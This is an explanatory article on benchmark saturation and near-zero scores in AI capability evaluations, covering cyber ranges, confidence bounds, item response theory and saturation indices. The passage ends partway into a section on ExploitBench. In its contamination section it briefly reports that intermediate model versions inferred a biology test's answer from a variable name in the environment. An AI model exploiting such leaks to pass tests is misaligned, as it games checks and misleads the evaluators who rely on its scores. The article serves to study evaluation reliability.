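# Benchmark saturation and near-zero scores in AI capability evaluations

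## What capability evaluations are for, and two ways they stop informing

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. Developers, governments and outside laboratories run these tests on new models to compare them, track progress and judge whether a model has become dangerous. The tests work best when models solve some of the tasks and fail others. The scores are much less informative when the leading models solve nearly all the tasks or almost none.

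One set of results from December 2026 shows both situations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and asked models to break into it. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

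The 0% score shows only that GPT-5.6 Sol did not finish this attack with the tools and budget AISI gave it. The model may have stalled at the outset or one step short of the end, and the score would be the same. The 100% score shows more, since a model that breaks into a network twelve times out of twelve is clearly able to. But it does not show how much better the defences would have to be before GPT-6.2 Astra started to fail. It also does not rank the two Astra models. Both scored 100%, but *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median run of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

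### The parts of an evaluation

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Claude developer Anthropic, sets out a common vocabulary. A task is a single problem with defined inputs and a criterion for success. Evaluators usually run several attempts at each task because a model's output varies between runs. A scoring rule, or grader, decides whether an attempt succeeded. A model that has to act over many turns also needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and passes the results back to it. Evaluators normally set a token budget as well, which caps the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt and so limits the computation it can use. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

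All of these parts can change the score. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out through the command line. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex scores 57.5% on it with one scaffold and 64.7% with another. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 65.4% at its highest effort setting and 55.1% at its lowest, where it writes 40% less text. Anthropic's engineers also found a gap of 6 percentage points on the same benchmark between the most and least generous allocations of computing resources.

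Scoring rules can distort results more than any of these factors. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults, including a grader that rejected the answer 96.12 because the reference answer was a longer decimal beginning 96.124991. Anthropic reports a score of 95% after the faults were fixed and the model was run with a less restrictive scaffold. Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, budget and repeated attempts. A low score after poor elicitation is weak evidence about the model.

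"Success rate" can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of tasks that a model completes, and a task may count as complete after one success or only after several in a row. If a model succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task, the chance that it succeeds at least once in three independent attempts is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that it succeeds all three times is 0.75³, or about 42%. Evaluators call the at-least-once measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. There is a decent argument for using it to measure dangerous capabilities, since an attacker who fails can often try again, but a pass@30 score is not comparable to a pass@1 score.

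### Saturation, near-zero performance and stagnation

Psychologists met both problems long before language models existed. They call it a ceiling effect when a test is too easy to rank the people taking it, as when university mathematicians all get full marks on an arithmetic paper written for ten-year-olds. A floor effect occurs when the test is too hard to rank them, as when ten-year-olds all score zero on a university exam. In AI evaluation, the ceiling effect is usually called saturation.

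Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation by two conditions. The top models' scores must be so close together that the differences could be noise, and those scores must be approaching the highest level the benchmark allows in practice. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation, which may occur because the models share a limitation, the measurement is too noisy, or the benchmark has defects. They also express the closeness of the scores as a numerical index.

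Near-zero performance, or the floor effect, occurs when models solve so few tasks that the score cannot distinguish them or show how close any of them is to success. When all the top models remain near zero, the result also meets the definition of stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues warn against reading a tight cluster of low scores as a sign that the task is solved. The term near-zero performance can also apply to a single model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy.

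The ceiling is often below 100%, and the floor is sometimes above 0%. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge from 2020, has four options per question, so guessing earns about 25%. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, which puts the practical maximum near 93%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4, and between 88% and 93% for all frontier models since 2024. MMLU could measure large differences between models for perhaps three years, while scores were between the floor and the ceiling.

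Models can reach human level on a benchmark without saturating it. Suppose that human experts average 60% and two models score 70% and 85%. With enough tasks, the benchmark still distinguishes the two models, and a better model could score higher. Akhtar and colleagues leave human baselines out of their definition of saturation for this reason, and because good baselines are often missing or inconsistent.

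Developers use "saturated" more loosely. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of the company's current cyber evaluations, reporting scores of about 100% on Cybench (pass@30) and 66% on CyberGym (pass@1). The Cybench score fits the definition, but the CyberGym score fits only if that benchmark's practical ceiling is far below 100%, which can't be determined from the score alone.

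### What each failure does to the three uses

Capability evaluations are most commonly used to compare models. NIST, the US standards agency, compared two Chinese models on a simulated attack under the same token limit. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Both scores are far from both ends of the scale, so the gap helps show how the models' capabilities differ.

Such gaps shrink near the ceiling. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol averages 94% on short tasks in network attack simulation and GPT-6 Astra averages 100%. Someone who saw only those scores might think the models were nearly equal, but on Zero Energy the same two models scored zero and full marks. On Irregular's evasion tasks, which test avoiding detection, the models score 51% and 52%, which looks more like stagnation. Two models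 from one developer are too few to establish that, and they may just be equally good at evasion.

Both failures can occur in a single report. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes how the consulting firm Booz Allen tested nine frontier models on finding software flaws. All nine scored near the maximum on a deliberately planted flaw and zero on a genuine flaw in a large software library. Yet Booz Allen also wrote that only Anthropic's models had spotted the genuine flaw, and that only one of them, Mythos, had understood it well enough to exploit it. This is hard to reconcile with the zeros, and The Next Web suggests that the zero applies to the scoring and not to every attempt. If so, neither score reflected a difference between the models that matters a lot to a defender.

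Evaluators also use the tests to track trends, which requires scores that can change. AISI has tested cyber capabilities since 2023. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025, and that a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. A reader who saw only the expert-level scores could easily mistake the zeros before April 2025 for a lack of progress, although models were improving on AISI's easier tasks during those years.

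Scores also change little near the top of the scale, where only the hardest tasks remain unsolved. A large improvement in a model adds only a point or two to its score, so Anthropic calls such results deceptive. A full score still has one modest use, because developers know they have broken something if a later version of the model drops below 100%.

The highest-stakes use of capability evaluations is deciding whether a model has reached a danger threshold. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, has a "Critical" level for cyber capability. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. No one can test this directly on real critical systems, so evaluators use substitutes. They often make a rule-out argument, inferring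 that a model lacks a dangerous capability because it fails easier tasks.

A near-zero score is sometimes the best possible result for that argument, but how reassuring it is depends on how hard the tasks are. If a model fails tasks far easier than the dangerous activity, the safety margin is wide, but when the tasks are about as hard as that activity, the size of the margin is unknown. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero on Zero Energy did not indicate that a successor would pass every time.

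Once a model passes the easier tasks, evaluators can no longer use them to rule out the harder capability, but the model may still lack it. Anthropic said of its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult", partly because its models were nearing or passing high scores on the early proxies. Similarly, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level in cyber for its then unreleased Astra model.

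### Cyber evaluations and the stages of an attack

Both failures are easiest to study in cyber evaluations, because attacks divide into stages and software can check whether an attack succeeded. Cyber scores have also risen from near zero to near the maximum in about two years. According to AISI, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks as late as spring 2024.

Two formats are the most common. One is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle borrowed from competitions among human specialists. The model gets access to a system with a weakness and must use that weakness to find a hidden string, the flag. Scoring only requires checking the string. AISI sorts its tasks into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. It allows up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two lower levels and up to 50 million on the two upper ones.

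Even an expert-level puzzle tests particular skills in isolation, whereas a real intruder has to combine many actions across many machines. A cyber range is a simulated computer network built to test that ability. In AISI's range The Last Ones, which NIST's comparison used, the task is a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) lists other formats, including question-and-answer tests of knowledge and uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with a model's help.

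To describe where in an attack a task belongs, evaluators borrow two schemes from cyber defence. The American defence company Lockheed Martin published a model of the attack chain with seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker gathers information about the target.
2. Weaponization: the attacker prepares the malicious software.
3. Delivery: the software reaches the target.
4. Exploitation: a weakness in the target lets the software run.
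5. Installation: the attacker secures a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: the attacker opens a channel for directing the compromised machines.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what the intrusion was for, such as stealing data.

Defenders value the chain because they can defeat an attack by stopping it at any stage. For an evaluator, this also means that a model that is weak at one stage may fail the whole attack, however strong it is at the others.

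The other scheme is MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE compiles from observed intrusions. It is a matrix whose columns are tactics, the attacker's intermediate goals, such as gaining initial access or getting data out. Each column lists the techniques attackers have used to achieve that goal, such as sending a deceptive email to a chosen person. ATT&CK is much more detailed than the attack chain but, unlike the chain, does not prescribe an order of events. An evaluator can place a capture-the-flag task in the matrix by the few techniques it requires, which usually fall within one or two stages of the chain. The Last Ones, by contrast, runs from reconnaissance to the takeover of the whole network.

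## Why scores near 0% and 100% carry little information

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network in all twelve runs, but its true success rate may well be below 100%. The true rate is the share of attempts that would succeed if evaluators could repeat the run forever, and twelve runs put only a loose limit on how far below 100% it could be.

### What an all-or-nothing count allows

The limit is easiest to derive for a model that fails every time. If its true success rate is p, each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would have made the observed result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that survives:

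p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all n attempts, the highest true success rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 22% for n = 12. For larger n this bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. By the same argument, if a model succeeds on all n attempts, the lowest compatible true rate is 0.05^(1/n), or about 78% for n = 12.

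| Attempts | Highest true rate compatible with no successes | Lowest true rate compatible with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 12 | 22% | 78% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 97% |
| 300 | 1% | 99% |

GPT-6.2 Astra might fail as often as one run in five. That hardly matters to a defender, for whom a 78% chance of a break-in is nearly as bad as certainty. The uncertainty around a score of zero matters much more. A model with a true success rate of 5% would more likely than not fail twelve times in a row and score zero. An attacker who could run the same model thirty times would have a 79% chance of getting in at least once. To push the upper bound on the success rate below 1%, evaluators would need 299 straight failures, which is hardly practical when one run takes hours.

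These bounds account only for chance variation across repeated attempts at one task under the same conditions, not for the effect of better elicitation or a different network.

### Why the usual error bars fail

Most evaluators who report uncertainty use a formula that treats the score as normally distributed. For a score s from n attempts, the 95% interval is s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n). When s is 0 or 1, the term under the root is zero, so the interval has no width and twelve successes out of twelve are reported as "100% ± 0". Eleven out of twelve gives an interval from 76% to 107%.

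The formula also misleads in less extreme cases. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations with known true success rates and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the formula's nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also performed poorly. It can't help with a full score, because resampling twelve successes always gives twelve successes.

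Bowyer and colleagues recommend replacing the usual formula with either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval. The Wilson method tests each candidate success rate using the spread that rate would produce, whereas the usual formula estimates the spread from the observed score. The Bayesian method starts by treating all success rates as equally likely and updates on the results. For twelve out of twelve, the Wilson interval runs from 76% to 100% and the Bayesian one from 75% to 99.8%. Both lower limits are slightly below the 78% given earlier, mainly because these intervals allow for error in both directions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for small pass-or-fail evaluations, after comparing intervals on synthetic and real data.

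Near-zero standard errors also complicate measures of saturation. Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the top models by its standard error, and they have to add a small constant for the rare benchmarks where near-perfect scores make that error almost zero.

### Ability, difficulty and the logistic curve

Evaluators want to measure ability, but near 0% and 100% a large difference in ability makes a very small difference to the success rate. Scores there carry little information about ability even though the success rate itself, in percentage points, is easiest to estimate precisely near the extremes. With 100 attempts, the standard error is 5 points at a true rate of 50% and only 1 point at 99%.

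Item response theory, a statistical framework from educational testing, makes this precise. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, both on the same scale. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b))

A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. Each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7. This raises a 50% success rate to 73%, but a 99% rate only to 99.6%. Time horizon estimates use the same logistic curve, with the time a skilled person needs for a task as a proxy for its difficulty.

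Statisticians define the information an attempt gives about ability as the square of the curve's slope divided by the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. The slope is how fast the success rate p changes with ability. For the logistic curve it equals p(1 − p), and the variance is also p(1 − p), so the information is p(1 − p) too. Near 0% and 100% the variance shrinks, but the squared slope shrinks faster, so the information approaches zero.

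| Success rate on the task | Success rate after one more unit of ability | Information per attempt | Tasks needed to match one task at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 0.048 | about 5 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.0099 | about 25 |

A model that scores 1% is as hard to place on the scale as one that scores 99%, because the two scores carry the same amount of information. The same is true of 5% and 95%.

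### Forty tasks, together or spread out

Information adds up across independent tasks, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. An evaluator can therefore compare test designs before running any tasks. Suppose the budget covers 40 tasks with one attempt at each. One design gives every task a difficulty of 0, and the other spreads the difficulties evenly from −4 to 4.

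| | All 40 tasks at difficulty 0 | 40 tasks from −4 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error for a model of ability 0 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Standard error for a model of ability 3 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Expected successes at ability 3 | 38 | 33 |
| Expected successes at ability 4 | 39 | 36 |

A wide range of task difficulty makes ability estimates less precise for models in the middle of the range and more precise for models at the ends. For the model at 0, the 40 spread-out tasks give only as much information as about 19 tasks of difficulty 0, so about half of them are in effect wasted. For the model at 3, it would take about 81 tasks of difficulty 0 to match the 40 spread-out ones. The two suites are equally precise at an ability of about 2, where the model solves 88% of the tasks in the narrow suite.

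An evaluator who knows roughly how capable a model will be should therefore concentrate the tasks around that level of difficulty, as should one who only wants to know whether a model has passed a particular threshold. But evaluators often don't know how capable a new model will be, and they want to use the same suite on its successors, so a wide range of difficulty is usually better.

A benchmark gives less information when its tasks are concentrated at difficulties poorly matched to the models being tested. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) estimated the difficulty of questions from several common benchmarks. The questions in BoolQ and HellaSwag, which test reading and commonsense inference, have very similar difficulties, and models' results on them are nearly uniform, so each question gives little information. ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, has a much wider spread of difficulty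 and gives substantially more information per question. Its questions also vary more in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones, so the spread of difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

### A score of 50% that shows nothing

A benchmark suite can have an average score near the middle of the range and still carry little information, because information depends on the success rate for each task, and the average can hide those rates.

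On a suite of 20 tasks of difficulty −10 and 20 of difficulty 10, models of ability −3 and 3 would both solve all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones. Both would score 50%, although on the evenly spread suite they would solve about 7 and 33 of the 40 tasks, respectively. For a model of ability 0, the standard error of the ability estimate is about 23, on a scale where weak and strong models differ by perhaps 6. The headline score does not show this imprecision, and the usual formula gives it an ordinary-looking error bar of 15 points.

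A model's average score can be far from 0% and 100% even when it scores 0% or 100% on most individual tasks. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven AI agents 250 tasks that each involved finding and repairing security flaws in real software, with four attempts at each task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 64% of its attempts, but it passed 138 tasks on all four attempts and 68 on none, leaving only 44 with mixed results. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 58% of its attempts and had mixed results on 92 tasks.

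CWE-bench is still far from being a suite of only trivial and impossible tasks, because the agents fail on different tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved, GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never solved, and there were only 20 tasks that none of the eleven agents solved. A task that one model always passes and another always fails separates those two models very well. An evaluator looking for uninformative tasks should count those that every model passes or every model fails, as well as looking at repeated attempts by a single model.

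A gap in the difficulty scale, where a benchmark has no questions, is a milder form of the same defect. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated question difficulties for 25 benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1. Eight benchmarks had a gap of at least 0.1. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, had a gap of 0.18. HumanEval had a gap of 0.17 despite having 164 programming problems, so small size isn't the only cause.

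Sun and colleagues also proved that if a model improves only on a band of difficulty no wider than the largest gap, no statistical test can guarantee detecting the improvement better than chance, however many times evaluators repeat the questions. Repeating them makes the existing measurements more precise but doesn't add questions inside the gap. The theorem describes the worst case, though. In the logistic model, a gain in ability raises the success rate on every task at least slightly, so results on either side of the gap would reflect some of the gain. Real improvements probably fall between these two cases. To narrow the gaps, Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing questions to a target difficulty. Adding three new questions per benchmark shrank the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

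### How far the assumptions hold

The 40-task example assumes that a single ability governs all the tasks, which seems to be a decent first approximation for agents. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) fitted the simple logistic model to agents' results and measured how well it ranked successes above failures. The model scored 0.937, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it was tested on the same results it was fitted to. An agent's fitted "ability" also includes the quality of its scaffold, and a task's fitted "difficulty" includes the strictness of its grader.

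There is evidence on the other side. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor fitted poorly and explained 47% of the variation between models, while three factors explained 77%. Those benchmarks measure what models tend to do, such as refusing harmful requests, so the result may not apply to capabilities. In CWE-bench, the leading agent varies by class of security weakness. This is weak evidence on its own, because each class has only 17 to 40 tasks and the four best agents are within three points of each other overall.

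The near-identical scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's evasion tasks are more puzzling, because a gain in a shared ability should be most visible when scores are near 50%. Either evasion depends on a separate ability, or most of the tasks are trivial or out of reach for both models, and the average scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

The Rasch model also assumes that all tasks separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that this sharpness, called discrimination, varied about tenfold within every benchmark they tested. A common extension gives each task its own discrimination a. A higher a makes the success curve steeper, and the task's information becomes a²p(1 − p). Under the Rasch model, two models that attempt the same tasks and solve the same number get the same ability estimate, whichever tasks they solved. Under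 the extension, the estimate also depends on which tasks they solved, which can change the ranking of models. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a commonsense benchmark, but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The first did better on the harder questions, which were also the more discriminating ones.

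The assumption that tasks are independent is probably the weakest one for cyber evaluations, where several tasks may share a piece of software or a network. If the 40 tasks at difficulty 0 were eight groups of five near-copies, they would carry about as much information as eight tasks, and the standard error for a model at 0 would rise from 0.32 to 0.71. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions and found that, with little data, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave reliable intervals.

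Item response theory can recover some differences that a plain score compresses. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports different fitted abilities for models that all score above 95%. These differences could be noise, because standard errors are large near the ceiling, but Li and colleagues found some evidence that they are real. When they split WinoGrande's questions into random halves, model rankings from the two halves correlated at 0.981 using fitted ability and 0.943 using plain score.

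When a model scores exactly zero, the data fit better the lower its ability estimate goes, so the best estimate is minus infinity. A task's difficulty estimate also has no finite value if every model passes the task or every model fails it. Researchers often remove these cases before fitting. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) drops models that answer no question correctly, and Li and colleagues drop questions with an average score above 95%. A prior assumption about the range of abilities would give a finite estimate, but for a model with no successes that estimate would depend heavily on the assumption.

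### Adaptive testing

If tasks near a model's own level are the most informative, it makes sense to give different models different tasks. Computerized adaptive testing does this. The software starts with a task of middling difficulty, updates its estimate of the model's ability after each result, and then picks the unused task that is most informative at that estimate. It stops after a fixed number of tasks or once the standard error is small enough.

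Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, calibrated six benchmarks on the results of 102 language models and then tested six other models at many points during their training. On MMLU, adaptive selection used one-fiftieth as many questions as random selection, yet it gave steadier results and predicted performance on a related benchmark better. It also delayed saturation. Late in OLMo2-7B's training, its plain score on 500 random HellaSwag questions had stopped rising consistently, while the adaptive ability estimate kept climbing.

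Li and colleagues calibrated on a much larger pool of more than 3,000 models. They needed an average of 41 of HellaSwag's 5,600 questions to estimate ability with an average error of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random questions. The advantage over random selection is largest for short tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that ten adaptive questions estimated scores on three safety benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones, but by 50 questions random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

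Savings like these would be especially useful in cyber evaluations, where a single attempt can use tens of millions of tokens. But calibration requires results from many models on many tasks, and *Agent psychometrics* (2026) notes that task-level results are not public for many major agent benchmarks. Calibrations also become less accurate as new models are released. When Li and colleagues calibrated ARC on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the average error in estimated ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when the models were split at random.

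Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions no calibration model has solved all receive the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test quickly moves a model stronger than the calibration models to those questions, but it can't rank them by difficulty until someone refits the difficulties with new results. If the model solves them all, the test has no harder questions left.

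## How benchmarks saturate, and what renewing them achieves

Many benchmarks become too easy for leading models soon after release. To find out how many, Akhtar and colleagues collected the top five models' scores on each of 60 text-based benchmarks, most of which appear repeatedly in developers' model reports. They used these scores to compute an index of how far each benchmark had stopped distinguishing between the leading models.

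### The saturation index

The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical noise in that gap. If the two scores are s₁ and s₅, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/m]

Here m is the effective number of questions, which Akhtar and colleagues set at √n for a benchmark with n questions. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives the normalised gap R, and the index is

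S = exp(−R²)

The index equals 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores move apart. Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when the index is 0.7 or higher, which means the scores are less than about 0.6 standard errors apart.

A benchmark with 10,000 questions has an effective size of 100, which gives these results:

| Best score | Fifth-best score | Standard error of the gap | R | Index |
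|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | 3.4 points | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 85% | 4.2 points | 2.39 | 0.003 |
| 2% | 1% | 1.7 points | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The index is about the same whether models solve almost nothing or almost everything, because the formula measures only how close their scores are to each other. It leaves out their distance from the ceiling, the other half of the definition of saturation, because Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling. Readers therefore need the raw scores as well. LiveBench, a general benchmark whose developers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99, but its top five models score about 79%, within 1.1 points of each other. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation.

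The choice of √n also matters a lot. With 10,000 questions, the ordinary standard error of the gap between 95% and 93% is 0.34 points, so the best model leads by six standard errors, which is significant on any conventional test. Akhtar and colleagues shrink n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise almost never count as saturated. Shrinking n has some justification, since questions overlap and test set-ups vary in ways that the ordinary formula ignores, but this is not a reason to choose the square root in particular.

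On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%. Its saturation index is 0.92 when calculated with the square root of the test size, and would be 0.14 with the full 500. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full test size for all 60 benchmarks, the ranking from most to least saturated barely changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band on the five-band saturation scale, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any count of saturated benchmarks.

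### Age, expert authors and secrecy

With that caveat, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, and 14 of those had an index of 0.9 or more. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. This difference is not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a regression on all the benchmarks' properties.

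The other factor was size, with larger benchmarks less saturated. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because the saturation index is calculated using the number of questions, n. If two benchmarks have identical scores and one has 100 times as many questions, the larger benchmark's R² is ten times as large.

Age also confounds most of the other comparisons. English-only benchmarks are more saturated than multilingual ones, but they are also 16 months older on average. The 40 benchmarks with documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, are more saturated than the other 20 and about 21 months older. Models may have exploited the faults, older benchmarks may have been made less carefully, or researchers may have had longer to find the faults. More-cited benchmarks are more saturated too, but the association is no longer significant after controlling for age.

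Expert authorship looks more promising. It may delay saturation, though it evidently doesn't prevent it. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, although the groups differ so much in age that the comparison is shaky. Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as one example of an expert-made benchmark that had resisted saturation, but its original version, ARC-AGI-1, has since saturated. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed five models on it, all scoring between 97.5% and 98.5%.

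Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping test questions private makes no difference to saturation, but their sample has only four private benchmarks, against 56 public ones. If secrecy halved the risk of saturation, about one of the four would be saturated instead of two, and no statistical test could detect that difference. The data show only that private benchmarks can saturate too.

### Why scores reach the top

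The most obvious reason for a benchmark to saturate is that models have become good at what it tests. The best evidence comes from gains on tests whose answers no model can have seen, since leaked answers can't easily explain them. In SRE-Bench, a model must work out what a compiled program does without its source code, and the 262 tasks come from 19 privately written programs. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of them with one try at each task and 68.7% with four tries. GPT-6 Astra raised those scores to 88.0% and 99.2%. In Sandbox Bench, 21 of the 22 challenges rely on flaws that were not publicly known. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra solved ten of the challenges and Sol solved one.

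Training aimed at the test is harder to detect, and it need not involve cheating. A developer can train a model on similar tasks, or adjust the scaffold to the benchmark's format, until the model is better at the benchmark than at the work it is meant to measure. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that years of such optimisation explain why older benchmarks are more saturated, though they say their data can't identify the mechanism. Fresh tasks of the same kind would reveal this training, because the model would do worse on them than on the old ones.

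Contamination occurs when a model's training data contain the benchmark's questions or answers. Akhtar and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. Answers can also leak through the test environment. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some intermediate versions of Astra worked out that exactly one did from a variable name in the environment that included "single_true". OpenAI retired the test, although the hint doesn't seem to have helped much, since the final model scored 0%.

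Faulty answer keys, by contrast, lower scores. They create a practical ceiling below 100%, like the one near 93% on MMLU, and the best models cluster beneath it however capable they become. A model that scored well above the ceiling would probably have seen the answer key, because it would have to reproduce the key's errors.

In cyber evaluations the answer key is usually a program that checks the model's work, and it can be wrong too. In SEC-Bench Pro, models must find 183 vulnerabilities in two browser engines. OpenAI found that the public grader did not accurately detect whether a model had hit the intended flaw, which put an "error ceiling" on the scores. It added a second AI agent that audits each solution by checking whether it still works after the target code is repaired. OpenAI also dropped a set of AI research questions after a review found that some were not solvable under the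 test conditions. Akhtar and colleagues note a similar fault in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where some tests rejected working solutions.

### CyberGym Level 1

Several of these causes probably contributed to the rise in scores on *CyberGym*, one of the most widely quoted cyber benchmarks. It contains 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. In its main setting, Level 1, the model receives the unpatched code and a description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The best systems scored about 20% when the benchmark launched in June 2025.

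depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by a security company, traces what happened next. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies have since claimed more than 90%. These later scores also settle the question of whether CyberGym was saturated when Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66% in February 2026, as Anthropic then wrote. A practical ceiling of 66% would have ruled out 83.1% two months later, so there was still plenty of room.

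Scores now have less room to rise, and depthfirst found that some of the remaining failures are weak evidence of the model's ability. In some cases the description, the repair and the reference answer were inconsistent. In others the model triggered a different bug, or the crash report didn't match the expected one. depthfirst concludes that the difference between 90% and 95% may mostly reflect tuning to the benchmark. It has built its own internal replacement, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the faults it lists are specific and plausible.

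More measurements wouldn't solve this problem. With 1,507 tasks, a gap between 90% and 95% on CyberGym is about five standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the gap may have little to do with how well the two systems find vulnerabilities elsewhere.

High scores on Level 1 also hid an important difference between models. According to the trade newsletter CyberMaterial, an early version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's specialised security model, scored 81.8% on CyberGym. That is only 1.3 points below Mythos Preview. The research group Epoch AI argues that nearly saturated benchmarks like this one made it hard to see how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. Newer benchmarks, where models scored well below the maximum, showed the gap clearly.

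CyberGym has included a harder option, Level 0, from the start. It gives the model less information than Level 1, but most companies still publish Level 1 results. The research group behind CyberGym has now released a successor with 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering the whole process of finding a vulnerability, proving that it is real and repairing it.

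### ExploitBench, from 18 vulnerabilities to all 41

ExploitBench, one of the newer benchmarks that revealed the gap, lasted less than four months. Lee and Brumley (2026) published it in May to measure what happens after a model has triggered a bug. Anthropic explains this change of focus by noting that triggering a bug shows that it is reachable, but not that an attacker could do harm with it.

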